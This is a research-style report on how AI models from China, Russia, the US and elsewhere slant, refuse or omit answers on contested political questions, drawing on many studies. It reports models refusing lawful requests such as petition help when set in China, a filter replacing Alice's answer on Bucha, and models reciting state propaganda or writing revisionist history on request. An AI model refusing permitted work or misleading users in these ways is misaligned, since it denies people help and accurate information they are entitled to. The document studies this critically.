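Something similar may have happened at Nvidia, the American chip maker. On 28 September 2026, the German AI company Aleph Alpha published a test of 967 questions on subjects sensitive in China. Aleph Alpha found the Chinese party line in 17% of the answers from Nvidia's Nemotron Cascade 2, according to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026). It linked this to the model's post-training data, in which about 3,500 of 9.3 million examples came from DeepSeek and Qwen models.

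That is roughly one example in 2,700, whereas the 30 stock answers in the Taiwan experiment made up about 3% of the training set, so the experiment can't show that such a small share was enough. A few thousand examples could still matter if they were most of what the model saw about Taiwan or Xinjiang in post-training, but we can't tell that from the totals. Retraining Nemotron without those examples would test the explanation directly. Aleph Alpha also has a commercial reason to stress the danger, since it sells governments "sovereign" AI as an alternative to foreign models.

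Chinese developers have also reportedly trained models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial scale". Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

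Training on each other's outputs probably makes models converge on mathematics, programming and everyday advice, where developers have every reason to copy the best answer available. But on a contested question such as Taiwan, a Chinese company that copies an American answer must still get its model through China's security assessment, so it has to replace the answers that would have brought the two countries' models closer together.

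American developers face no equivalent test, so a Chinese model's answer that enters their training data may stay there unless someone looks for it. On questions sensitive to Beijing, distillation could therefore make some American models answer more like Chinese ones without having the opposite effect on Chinese models. This is an inference from the rules and a handful of cases, and nobody has measured it across many models.

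Distillation also complicates research that compares models by country. Cisco's *Models Don't Have Passports* (2026) points out that a publisher's nationality doesn't identify all the data and models its product derives from. If an American model has learned answers from Chinese models, comparing it with a Chinese model will understate how much the two would have differed through their developers' choices alone.

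### Retraining a model to remove its slant

The best-known attempt to remove a political line is R1 1776, a version of R1 retrained by Perplexity, an American AI search company. Perplexity identified about 300 censored subjects and trained the model on 40,000 questions about them in several languages. On the model's page, *R1 1776*, Perplexity promises "unbiased, accurate, and factual information" and describes its own evaluation on more than 1,000 examples.

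Perplexity did remove the refusals, at least in English. When Naseh and colleagues gave R1 1776 their 10,030 questions, it produced no stock answers or refusals. But when they had two OpenAI models compare its answers to 600 of the questions with the original R1's, one judged the original more accurate in 62.5% of cases and the other in 58%.

These verdicts come from AI judges. In one example, Perplexity's R1 1776 described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy. The judge found both claims false. The model no longer avoided the subject, but it would have misinformed readers in a different way.

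R1 1776 could also still repeat the political line in Chinese. When the China Media Project asked it in Chinese about Taiwanese identity in March 2025, the model replied that Taiwan had been an inalienable part of China since ancient times. The researchers called this work preliminary, and one answer can't show how often this happens. Compression may also undo some of the retraining. Developers often compress a model by storing its parameters less precisely, so that it costs less to run, and *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (2025) reports that doing this to R1 1776 could significantly change its behaviour. A company might therefore test one version for censorship while its customers use a compressed version that behaves differently.

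Later attempts have focused on refusals. Multiverse Computing's *Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking-Uncensored Release* (2025) offers a Qwen model without political refusals but with its other safety limits intact. In July 2026 the company released similar versions of Qwen 3.6 and GLM 5.1, another Chinese model. It says they respond about as often as models with no such restrictions (Multiverse Computing, 2026).

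Those results come from the company's own tests, and a response rate measures only how often a model answers, not whether its answers follow a political line. When Colville and colleagues tested Qwen2.5, an earlier model that Alibaba had left relatively open, it discussed the Tiananmen massacre in several languages, but its answers on religious freedom and human rights in Tibet followed the party line.

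The slant in Qwen2.5 also reached products built on it. Abeja, a Japanese company with a government grant to develop AI, used it as the base for a Japanese model. Asked in Japanese about human rights in Xinjiang, the model replied in Chinese, listed the allegations alongside Beijing's denials, and in one answer wrote that it was inclined to support the Chinese government's position. When a question used only the Japanese name for the Senkaku Islands, which Japan and China both claim, the model described them as under Japanese control. When the question also included the Chinese name, Diaoyu, the model described them as Chinese territory since ancient times.

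NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot for Muslim users, runs on DeepSeek's V3, and DeepSeek's staff helped build it. Colville and colleagues found that it could give balanced answers in English, but when asked in Chinese, or when a sensitive question contained typos, it tended to revert to DeepSeek's original training. They asked each question only a few times, so their cases show that a slant can survive adaptation, but not how often.

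Some companies don't try to remove a model's political line. In 2025 the China Media Project found that Nvidia was hosting a version of DeepSeek whose answers described Taiwan's return to China as an unstoppable historical trend. Nvidia left it to developers to adapt the model. An Indian company advertised an unaltered DeepSeek as the country's first "sovereign" AI, even though the model's answers suggested that parts of the Himalayas claimed by India were Chinese. The company ran the model on its own servers, which protected users' data but didn't change the answers.

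Those who do adapt a model may adapt it to suit their own government. Ola, an Indian technology company, appears to have modified R1 so that it answered questions about China that DeepSeek's own version refused. When asked to criticize Narendra Modi's government, Ola's version replied that the subject was beyond its abilities.

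## How do Chinese models answer questions China treats as sensitive?

Chinese models' answers about Chinese politics are the best-studied case of models differing on contested questions. Pan and Xu reported the most thorough of the early tests in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (*PNAS Nexus*, February 2026). They put 145 questions to four Chinese models and five American ones, asking almost every model each question in 100 separate conversations and shuffling the order each time. The questions came from events that China's government had censored on social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China, and Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually.

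When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused to answer 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT and two of Meta's Llama 2, refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. If refusal had nothing to do with a model's country, the four Chinese models would have the four highest refusal rates only once in 126 times. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the American models came from only two companies and so aren't fully independent, but a gap this wide is hard to attribute to chance.

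Pan and Xu also counted completely inaccurate answers, which missed the core of the correct answer. An answer about Gao Yu, for example, fell into this category if it didn't identify her as a journalist whom the authorities had arrested. Some inaccurate answers disputed the question, which Pan and Xu call refutation. One model replied that no official information in China showed Wei Jingsheng to be a democracy activist. Other answers avoided the main point. One about internet censorship described the government as managing the internet in accordance with the law and never mentioned the Great Firewall, China's system for blocking foreign websites. The rest were fabricated. One model described Liu Xiaobo, who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in a Chinese prison, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons.

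The fabrication about Liu is odd because it matches nobody's political line. Beijing regarded him as a criminal but never claimed he was Japanese. Pan and Xu note that such errors can come from filtering, but also from a model fabricating an answer because its training data contained too little about the subject.

Chinese and American models differ less consistently in inaccuracy than in refusal. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but the rate was 8.3% for both BaiChuan and ChatGLM, within the 6% to 10% range of OpenAI's models.

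### How much of this is government censorship?

Chinese models might refuse more often for non-political reasons, such as their developers having less money and computing power, or customers with different tastes. To test this, Pan and Xu chose 30 less sensitive questions from the 145, leaving out those about dissidents and crackdowns. They confirmed that Baidu's search engine, which is subject to Chinese censorship, returned information on each subject. On these questions, the gap in refusals between Chinese and American models was much smaller, and the two groups' answers were about equally long. If the Chinese models refused because they were badly built, they should have refused these questions too.

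This check rules out poor engineering better than it rules out the effects of training text. If Baidu returned information on a subject, a model had Chinese web pages to learn from, whereas censors had removed much of what people wrote about the protests and dissidents in the other questions. A model that had read little about a banned protest might reply that it didn't know, and Pan and Xu's keyword search counted "I don't know" as a refusal. But ignorance is unlikely to explain most of the refusals, because the Chinese models also refused more than the American ones in English, and Naseh and colleagues later got DeepSeek's R1 to answer almost everything it had withheld.

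The version of ChatGLM in the test came out before China's Interim Measures took effect on 15 August 2023, and it refused far less often than the three Chinese models released afterwards. The American models' refusal rates changed little over the same period. This would be expected if the rules caused the refusals, but the comparison depends on a single earlier model, and ChatGLM's academic origins might explain its openness just as well.

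Pan and Xu compared finished models without observing the decisions behind them, so they conclude only that regulation may be an important factor in the refusals. They also sent their questions through the interface that developers use, so they didn't measure everything an ordinary user would see. In manual tests, some questions led Ernie Bot's app to end the conversation and erase it.

The percentages also describe old models. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023 and the fourth from early 2025.

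### Newer models refuse less and recite more

Reports about Chinese models in early 2025 were mostly about refusals. Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (February 2026) covered two reports of a different problem, that the models spread narratives favourable to Beijing.

*How pro-China are Chinese models?* (Ozerov, 2026), a broader test from October 2026, found the same pattern. Ozerov asked Chinese, American and other models hundreds of open questions about China and scored the answers from −1 (least pro-China) to +1 (most pro-China). DeepSeek's latest model still refused many political questions. Other recent Chinese models rarely refused, and often endorsed official positions instead. Ozerov works for Vals AI, which sells evaluations of AI models and so benefits if customers believe the differences between models are worth paying to measure.

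China's release test limits refusals, which would encourage this change. Refusals also annoy customers, so companies may have had a commercial reason to reduce them. A user in 2026 is more likely than one in 2023 to get an answer that follows the official line, and may believe it.

Some Chinese models criticise China's government. When Ozerov asked Zhipu's GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, it answered yes and described the violations as "extensively documented" by the United Nations, journalists and others.

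One answer is a poor guide to a whole family of models, though. GLM-5.3, from the same family as the model that gave this answer, is among the more pro-China models in Ozerov's ranking. When the publication Lingua Sinica tested the earlier GLM-4.7, the model couldn't answer sensitive questions and repeated China's official position on Taiwan. *Europe, we have a problem* (Mendès France, 2026) tested a GLM model that the French company Mistral offers its customers, and classed 47% of the model's English answers as propaganda or refusals.

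The ranking also shows that a model's country is a good but imperfect guide to its likely answers on Chinese politics. The six most pro-China models are all Chinese, with DeepSeek's R1 at the top. But South Korea's Solar Pro 4 comes next, ahead of several Chinese models, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranks as more pro-China than MiMo V2.6 Pro, from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

Aleph Alpha, the German company that found the party line in one of Nvidia's models, got starker results when it put the same 967 questions to six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. According to Jarvis AI, only 17% to 41% of their answers were balanced. The rest repeated the official position, changed the subject or refused. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 gave balanced answers 70% of the time and Mistral Small 92%.

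Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI, so it has a commercial interest in these results. It did publish its method and sample answers, and the best result that Jarvis AI reports belongs to a European competitor. It would also be hard to produce such a large gap between Claude and the Chinese models through scoring alone. But Aleph Alpha chose the questions because they were sensitive in China, so its figures don't measure how often Chinese models give slanted answers in ordinary use. It found that the models gave mostly balanced answers to general questions unrelated to China.

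Despite the move away from refusing, DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused about two-thirds of Aleph Alpha's questions. When it does answer, it follows the official line closely. *Model Audit*, an online comparison of models that removes refusals before scoring, rates V4 Pro the most pro-China model in both English and Chinese, with about 40 times the odds of the average model. In English, V4 Pro described China's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy", the Communist Party's own term.

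Chinese models also still omit some sensitive events. CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* (2026) describes research in which Alibaba's Qwen didn't acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong.

### The same request in China, abroad and in an invented place

Models from different countries differ in many ways besides their politics, which weakens comparisons between them. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by comparing each model with itself. The researchers wrote requests in the voice of citizens who wanted help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition or criticising a policy. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or a fictional place, that differed only in the names of the cities and the word for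 the government.

These are the shares of requests that the models openly refused in English:

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

Moonshot's Kimi gave a detailed plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city. When researchers changed the city names to Chinese ones, it declined and pointed the user to official channels. General caution about petitions can't explain the difference, because it would have led Kimi to refuse both requests.

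The Chinese models were also more likely to refuse requests that involved organising people. They refused 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion and 59.7% of those that would bring people together. Even when the activity supported the government, the rates were 23.6% and 53.7%. Earlier research on Chinese social media similarly found that censors often left criticism online but removed posts that could help people act together.

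The models were less tolerant than those censors. They refused 42% of requests to criticise the government that didn't involve organising anyone. They don't seem to have mistaken criticism for mobilisation. When Liu and colleagues separately asked the models to classify the same requests, the three that never refused this task correctly labelled political criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time. Developers may make their models cautious because they could be punished for allowing too much but face little risk for allowing too little. The experiment can't distinguish this from other explanations, such as the effects of safety training or of state media in the training text.

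People learn what others believe partly from petitions and public campaigns, so restrictions on organising could affect shared ground. Someone who gets help with a private complaint but not with a petition can still hold their opinion, but may never find out how many people share it. So far this is an inference, because Liu and colleagues measured how the models behaved, not how that behaviour affected users.

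The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, for reasons the study doesn't establish. Their developers may worry that political activity could endanger a user in China, which would be a quite different motive from a Chinese company's. Whatever the motive, the person who wanted help with a petition in Shanghai would not have received it.

The comparison between countries was inconclusive. Liu and colleagues used 58 harmful political requests, such as requests for help rigging elections or staging coups, and 58 nonpolitical requests of similar severity. The gap between Chinese and American refusal rates was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests. But the comparison covered only eight models, four of them Chinese. Of the 70 possible ways to label four of the eight as Chinese, about 17 would have produced a difference at least as large (p = 0.243),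 so the result could easily be due to chance. The difference disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

The lack of a clear difference on harmful requests is little evidence of how the models answer questions of fact, so it doesn't contradict Pan and Xu's finding. Pan and Xu mostly asked for information that American developers have little reason to withhold, such as who a dissident was, whereas any company might forbid its models to help plan a coup.

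### Official phrases in answers about other countries

Chinese rules on AI content mainly concern what models say about China, but they can also affect answers about other countries. A researcher at the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), a think tank in Slovakia, asked four Chinese models the same 40 questions about each of 37 places, including Taiwan. The questions ranged from cuisine and geography to elections, human rights and foreign policy.

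CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) gives Kimi K2.5's answer to a question about how Australia views the international order. The answer began with a sentence about Australia, then praised China's peaceful development "under the leadership of the Communist Party of China" and expressed hope for cooperation between the two countries, but did not give Australia's view. Answers across models and countries repeated the same phrases, including "non-interference in internal affairs", "win-win cooperation" and Xi Jinping's slogan "a community with a shared future for mankind".

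Each answer received a score from 0 to 3. A score of 2 meant that material about China displaced much of the answer, and a 3 meant that the answer barely mentioned the country in the question. Excluding Taiwan, 551 of the 5,760 answers in English (just under 10%) scored 2 or 3, and about two-thirds of those scored 3. On the ten most sensitive topics, the rate of answers scoring 2 or 3 was 41% for Kimi and 35% for DeepSeek V3.2, compared with 14% for Qwen 3.5 and 8% for GLM-5. The rates were much higher in Mandarin for every model except Qwen.

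The topic mattered more than the country. Questions about food, geography and education drew normal answers, while questions about political opposition or press freedom could set off the official phrases whether the country was a friend or a rival of China. CEIAS suggests that keywords trigger this behaviour. The results fit that explanation, but the test never reworded a question while keeping its topic the same, so the models may have been reacting to the topic rather than to particular words.

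The models treated Taiwan differently. In 81% of the 160 answers about it, official Chinese content made up much or all of the text, even when the question had nothing to do with politics. When asked about Taiwan's national cuisine, Qwen first stated that the island was an inalienable part of China. Qwen was otherwise one of the least affected models, yet it failed 97.5% of the questions about Taiwan. A company can evidently train or instruct a model to follow the official position much more strictly on one subject than on most others.

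The test has several weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude scored the answers, with no blinded panel of human judges. The researcher asked each model each question only once per language, though at a setting that makes repeated answers nearly identical. The questions also went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to the companies hosting each model. Those companies can add their own instructions or run altered versions, so the results describe what an OpenRouter user would have seen in April 2026 and may not hold for the models themselves.

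Answers about each country's policy on Taiwan are particularly hard to score. The models did worst on this topic, with an average failure rate of 71% in English. But some governments, such as Russia's and Pakistan's, officially regard Taiwan as part of China, so an accurate account of their policy would closely resemble Beijing's. The scoring rules allowed relevant mentions of China, so the judge may have handled this correctly, but the published rates don't show whether it did.

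Other researchers have found similar spillovers. Jarvis AI reports that when Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the model began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's management of the internet. DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription nearby praises Mao Zedong. Ozerov found that some models, including OpenAI's latest image model, used Beijing's terms for Taiwan while doing routine tasks. People are less likely to notice a political term in a routine document than in an answer to a question about Taiwan, because they aren't looking for one.

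### What counts as slant, and who decides?

The figures from these tests can't be put on a single scale, because each counts something different:

| Test | What counts against a model | What the measure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and Xu | Refusals, and answers that lack the key facts | Answers with the right facts and an official framing |
| Ozerov | Agreement with official positions, or a favourable view of the government | Whether the favourable statement is true |
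| Aleph Alpha | Answers that aren't balanced | Whether the subject calls for balance |
| Liu and colleagues | Open refusals of a request for help | Answers that avoid the request without refusing |
| CEIAS | Irrelevant or official material about China | Errors about the country in the question |

Ozerov's measure includes answers that portray the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective, so a true statement can count as slant. For example, China has greatly reduced extreme poverty since the 1980s, and an answer that said so would be correct but would also agree with an official narrative. A balanced answer, on the other hand, can be misleading. Soldiers killed civilians in Beijing in June 1989, and an answer that gave equal weight to claims that this did and did not happen would mislead readers.

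Testers also have to apply the definition, and they increasingly use another AI model to do it. *Attempting to quantify Chinese bias in open source LLMs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports a test that rated OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the least biased model, but the post notes that the AI judge was closely related to that model. The test also rated a Qwen model as much less biased than one from the Chinese company MiniMax, while Ozerov ranked a newer Qwen model as more pro-China than a newer MiniMax model. The companies may have changed their models, or the two tests may have measured different things.

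Comparing automated scores with human judgements partly shows how reliable the scores are. Liu and colleagues had two AI reviewers sort the answers, and the results closely matched those of human coders on a sample of 480. But recognising a refusal is relatively easy. Pan and Xu's automated scores for factual accuracy agreed with human judgements 83% of the time, which is too low to distinguish an 8% error rate from a 6% one.

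Human judges from different countries might also disagree with one another. China Media Project's *How AI is tested for loyalty* (2025) describes two tests used by Chinese developers, C-Eval and CMMLU, which are built from real Chinese exam questions. Most of the questions cover ordinary subjects such as literature and traffic rules. But CMMLU also has a section on "security study", with questions about China's military and American strategy. China Media Project argues that this section goes beyond correcting for cultural bias and tests whether a model reflects the party-state's political demands. A model could lose marks there for an answer that Aleph Alpha would call balanced.

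The fragmentation argument avoids part of this problem because it depends on how far apart two models' answers are, not on which one is correct. Two tests that count opposite answers as correct could still measure the same distance between a Chinese model and an American one, but only if they scored both models on the same questions in the same way and treated refusals consistently.

Refusals can change a ranking on their own. Ozerov's charts let readers count them as neutral, count them as fully pro-China or leave them out. Suppose that model A refuses 60 of 100 questions, gives the official line on 30 and criticises the government on ten. Model B never refuses, gives the official line on 60 and criticises the government on 40. With a score of +1 for an official-line answer and −1 for a critical one, the results are:

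| How refusals count | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| As neutral (0) | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Left out | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| As pro-China (+1) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The two models are equally slanted under the first rule, but A is four times as slanted as B under the third. Reporting refusals separately makes the most sense for predicting what users will come to believe, because users learn no position from a refusal.

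Chinese models sometimes deflect a request instead of openly refusing it. When Liu and colleagues repeated their experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' replies did this, for instance by recommending official channels, compared with 2% in English. A test that counted only open refusals would have recorded these replies as help.

Scores also changed, sometimes substantially, when Ozerov required models to answer yes or no. The models were then much more likely to reason about what answer the test expected. A model limited to yes or no can't set out both sides of the dispute over Taiwan, so it can look more decided than it would in conversation.

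A model's setting can also change its answers. Ozerov found that models were generally less pro-China when told in their instructions that an American company was using them. Chinese models also tended to be less pro-China when they ran inside software for coding agents, which carry out programming tasks. A company that tests a model with yes-or-no questions may therefore get quite different answers when it deploys the model as an agent.

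## How do Russian, American and other models answer contested questions?

Russian models, like Chinese ones, give guarded answers about their own country's politics. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) compared how 14 models from the United States, France, Israel, China and Russia described 2,371 political figures. Each request was "Tell me about" followed by a name, in whichever of the six official UN languages the model supported.

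Overall, the models refused only 3.3% of the time. But YandexGPT and GigaChat, from the Russian companies Yandex and Sberbank, refused very often in Russian, and most often about people born in Russia. Both sometimes gave the same stock reply about different people, which suggests that a filter had replaced the model's answer. The restrictions are probably meant for a domestic audience, since a company worried mainly about its reputation abroad would have little reason to be strictest in Russian.

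Among the Western models, Google's Gemini refused most often when its default safety filters were on, and it was most cautious about people from the United States and other developed countries. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often when asked about Chinese figures. So caution about domestic politics isn't confined to models from authoritarian countries, although the companies' reasons may be very different.

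Noels and colleagues measured omissions separately. An AI reviewer recorded whether each description credited or blamed the person in relation to international crimes, human rights and the UN's development goals. The researchers counted an omission when a model left out a point that at least 80% of the models made about that person. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan, YandexGPT and Anthropic's Claude tended to omit the most. All three write relatively short answers, which may partly explain this. Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often left things out.

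### Alice and the war in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is a harder test for a Russian company, because Russia has punished "false information" about its armed forces since March 2022. In January 2026, the Policy Genome project published an audit of six chatbots, which Nilsson-Julien (2026) describes in *Russia's war in Ukraine*. The project's founder, Ihor Samokhodskyi, asked each chatbot seven questions about Russian propaganda claims, in English, Ukrainian and Russian. Two independent evaluators scored the 126 answers, according to Res Publica.

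Yandex's assistant, Alice, endorsed the Kremlin's claims on six of the seven questions in Russian and refused to answer six in English. DeepSeek endorsed two of the claims in Russian but was mostly accurate in English and Ukrainian. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok endorsed none, and 86% to 95% of their answers were accurate.

Seven questions are too few for precise percentages. One different answer would move Alice's score in one language by 14 points. Samokhodskyi chose the questions to cover known propaganda claims, so they aren't a random sample of questions about the war. Even in a random sample, six out of seven would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 42% to almost 100%. The audit is good evidence that Alice repeats some of these claims in Russian, but it doesn't measure how often Alice does so in ordinary use.

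Samokhodskyi also recorded Alice answering a question in English about Bucha, the town near Kyiv where Russian troops killed civilians in 2022. Alice first wrote that Russian forces were responsible, but a refusal replaced this answer seconds later, much as happened on Qwen's website with the name of China's leader. In an opinion article, *I tested Russia's AI*, Samokhodskyi concludes that Alice "knows the truth" and that its makers programmed it to hide this. But his method page, *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, states that the aim is "not to prove intent or infer causality". The recording shows that something overrode the model's first answer. A filter that only blocks answers, however, could not have produced Alice's claim in Russian that the massacre was staged. That claim must have come from the model's training, instructions or search results.

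In May 2024, the head of Russia's presidential human rights council, Valery Fadeyev, criticised Alice and a rival Russian chatbot, Marusia, for avoiding questions about Bucha and the legal status of Donetsk and Luhansk, and noted that ChatGPT did answer, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia's Human Rights Chief Slams Chatbots for Dodging Ukraine War Questions* (2024). Alice's replies in January 2026 suggest a shift like the one in Chinese models, from refusing to answer to giving the official line, though two snapshots with different questions can't establish a trend. Both snapshots predate Russia's AI law of July 2026, so that law's values check can't have caused any shift between them.

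### How models from different regions judge political figures

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), from the same Ghent University group as Noels, ran a larger study that looked at moral judgements instead of refusals. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators*, since published in *npj Artificial Intelligence*, they had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures. They then showed each model its own description in a new conversation and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a scale from very negative to very positive. Tags such as "equality" or "nationalisation" linked each figure to political causes.

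The two models from the Gulf, Jais from the United Arab Emirates and Silma from Saudi Arabia, differed most from the rest. They gave relatively low ratings to figures associated with human rights, equality and minority groups, while Western models rated these figures relatively highly. Russian models gave relatively high ratings to figures associated with nationalisation, Marxism and anti-imperialism. Compared with Chinese models in Chinese, American models in English gave higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, and lower ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

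That last comparison mixes the effect of a model's origin with the effect of language. The regional averages may do so too, because Buyl and colleagues tested each model only in the languages it supported, and the Gulf models were built mainly for Arabic. Each model also rated its own answers. A Chinese model and an American one might score the same paragraph about a dissident differently, so the results reflect how a model rates text as well as what it writes.

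The ratings varied most along an axis from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, which accounted for 54.7% of the variation and divided American models from one another. Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were at opposite ends, with Meta's models closer to Gemini and OpenAI's and Anthropic's closer to Grok. A second axis, from criticism of China to support for a multipolar world, accounted for 11.3%. Chinese models also differed among themselves. Alibaba's Qwen was more sympathetic to the United States and Europe than Baidu's Wenxiaoyan was.

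An American who uses Gemini and a neighbour who uses Grok could therefore read different descriptions of the same politician, which would add to division within a bloc. The differences may be small, though. Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, said the effects "may be relatively small when considered in isolation" (Dolan, 2026, *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*).

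### Western models take sides too

American models can seem neutral to Western readers because their assumptions are familiar. Chupilkin (2026), in *Geopolitical alignment*, tested for such assumptions by asking four models to score two technical policies from 0 to 100. One was a shared digital customs platform and the other a shared system for reporting cyber incidents. The only thing that changed was which foreign power supported the policy. These are the average scores:

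| Model | US support | EU support | Chinese support | Russian support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.5 | 78.6 | 66.6 | 63.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | 72.0 | 72.0 | 54.5 | 56.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.0 | 83.0 | 49.9 | 36.2 |
| DeepSeek | 85.2 | 83.5 | 84.8 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek, asked to justify its score | 74.8 | 74.5 | 61.5 | 47.8 |

Some of these deductions for Russian support could be reasonable. A government might hesitate to share details of cyberattacks through a system that Russia supports, and Claude deducted far more points for Russian support on the cyber policy than on the customs one. Gemini's scores are harder to defend on those grounds, since it rated the customs platform 48.5 points lower with Russian support than with American support. Either way, the models made a political judgement nobody had asked for, and a user who didn't ask for reasons would have seen only a number.

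DeepSeek treated the four powers almost equally until Chupilkin asked for a short justification. It then marked down China and Russia much as the American models did, writing that Russian support "may signal ulterior motives". Gemini became more lenient when asked for a justification. The experiment is small, with two policies and ten runs for each combination, but it shows that a Chinese model can express the same suspicions of China as its American competitors.

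Other research finds that a model's country can be a poor predictor of the side it takes. *PowerBench* (2026) tested 24 models on requests that would shift power from one party to another, with the user and the target in countries on opposite sides of the US-China rivalry. The models' refusals were geopolitically biased, but in the same direction for American and Chinese models. *Poli-Bias* (2026) found that every model it tested treated countries in conflict more unevenly than fictional or uncontested ones. Some models refused a task for one country and completed it for the other.

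European models don't reliably take a European view. *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (Bladon and Bent, 2026) compared seven open-weight models before and after post-training, using scenarios that forced a choice between two countries, and traced geopolitical bias to post-training. Mistral, a French model, favoured France only when prompted in French.

### Rival national accounts of history

Historical disputes test more directly whether a model supports its own country. For *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025) collected 109 events, each with conflicting accounts from two of four powers (the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union). They gave each model a neutral description of the event and both accounts. The model could choose one account, rate both equally correct or reject both.

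GigaChat, the Russian model, chose the American account over the Soviet one 64% of the time. On disputes between the United States and China, GigaChat chose the American account 71% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini 81%. Alibaba's Qwen most often called the American and Chinese accounts equally correct. Most of the researchers work at Russian institutes, one of them at Sberbank's AI division, so they had no obvious motive to find that a Russian model favours American accounts.

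The test can't establish that this is a bias towards the United States, as the researchers call it, because they didn't rate how accurate the accounts were and had AI models draft some of them. A fair reader would also choose the American account of an event if it was more accurate or better written. When the researchers labelled each account with its country, GigaChat's preference for the American one fell from 71% to 14%, and it mostly called the two equally correct, so its earlier preference evidently didn't come from favouring the United States by name.

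Instructing the models to be unbiased made little difference. GPT-4o-mini chose the American account over the Chinese one 83% of the time, up from 81%, and GigaChat did so 67% of the time, down from 71%. Each model gave only 42 answers on these disputes, so these changes amount to one or two answers. When told to answer as "a Chinese patriot", all four models chose the Chinese account at least 93% of the time. Apparently, a company or government can make a chatbot partisan with one sentence of hidden instructions, even though users can't make it fair by asking.

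Disputes in East Asia show more loyalty to the home country, at least in one model. Kim and Kim (2025), in *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs*, tested small models from South Korea, China, Japan and the United States, along with GPT-4, on four disputes:

- whether the ancient kingdom of Goguryeo, which covered parts of today's Korea and northeastern China, belongs to Korean or Chinese history;
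- whether South Korea or Japan owns the islets called Dokdo or Takeshima;
- Japan's wartime sexual slavery of Korean "comfort women";
- whether China or Japan owns the Senkaku or Diaoyu Islands.

The Korean model, Bllossom, favored Korea in 31 of its 48 answers on the three disputes involving Korea, and the other side in only six. The Chinese model, an early Qwen, favored China in 14 of its 32 answers on Goguryeo and the Senkakus, but in none of the eight it gave in English. The Japanese model did not consistently favor Japan. The test used just 16 basic questions, each in four languages. The models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so newer ones could behave quite differently.

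The dispute over comfort women differs from the other three. The Chinese and American models tended to side with Korea on it, which Kim and Kim score as agreement with a national perspective. But Japan's government acknowledged in 1993 that its military had been involved in the system and that many women had been recruited against their will. A model that reports this is describing well-documented history, whereas answering that Dokdo belongs to Korea means taking a side on sovereignty.

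For *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (2026), Ortu, Yook and colleagues wrote a factual and a revisionist account of each of 500 events in 45 countries and regions. They asked models to describe each event in 11 forms, such as a museum label or a newspaper article. Three AI judges decided whether each answer was closer to the factual account.

| Model | Not factual, neutral request | Not factual, revisionist version requested |
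|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini (US) | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini (US) | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B (China) | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (China) | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B (France) | 31.6% | 96.9% |

All five models mostly followed the factual version when given a neutral request, and Qwen did nearly as well as the American models. Mistral's poor result is probably due more to its small size, only seven billion parameters, than to its French origin. All the models largely complied when the user asked for the revisionist version. People who already believe their government's account of a massacre could therefore get it from a foreign model as well as from a domestic one if they asked for it.

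### Does "neutral" mean Western?

When Policy Genome asked Grok in an audit who provoked the conflict in Ukraine, it called the question "highly contentious" and said the answer depended on one's perspective. Policy Genome criticised this as false balance. But Aleph Alpha's test of Chinese models gave credit for balanced answers on subjects that are sensitive in China. A critic in Beijing or Moscow could point out that a model does well on both tests by answering as a mainstream Western newspaper would, giving two sides on Taiwan but only one on Ukraine.

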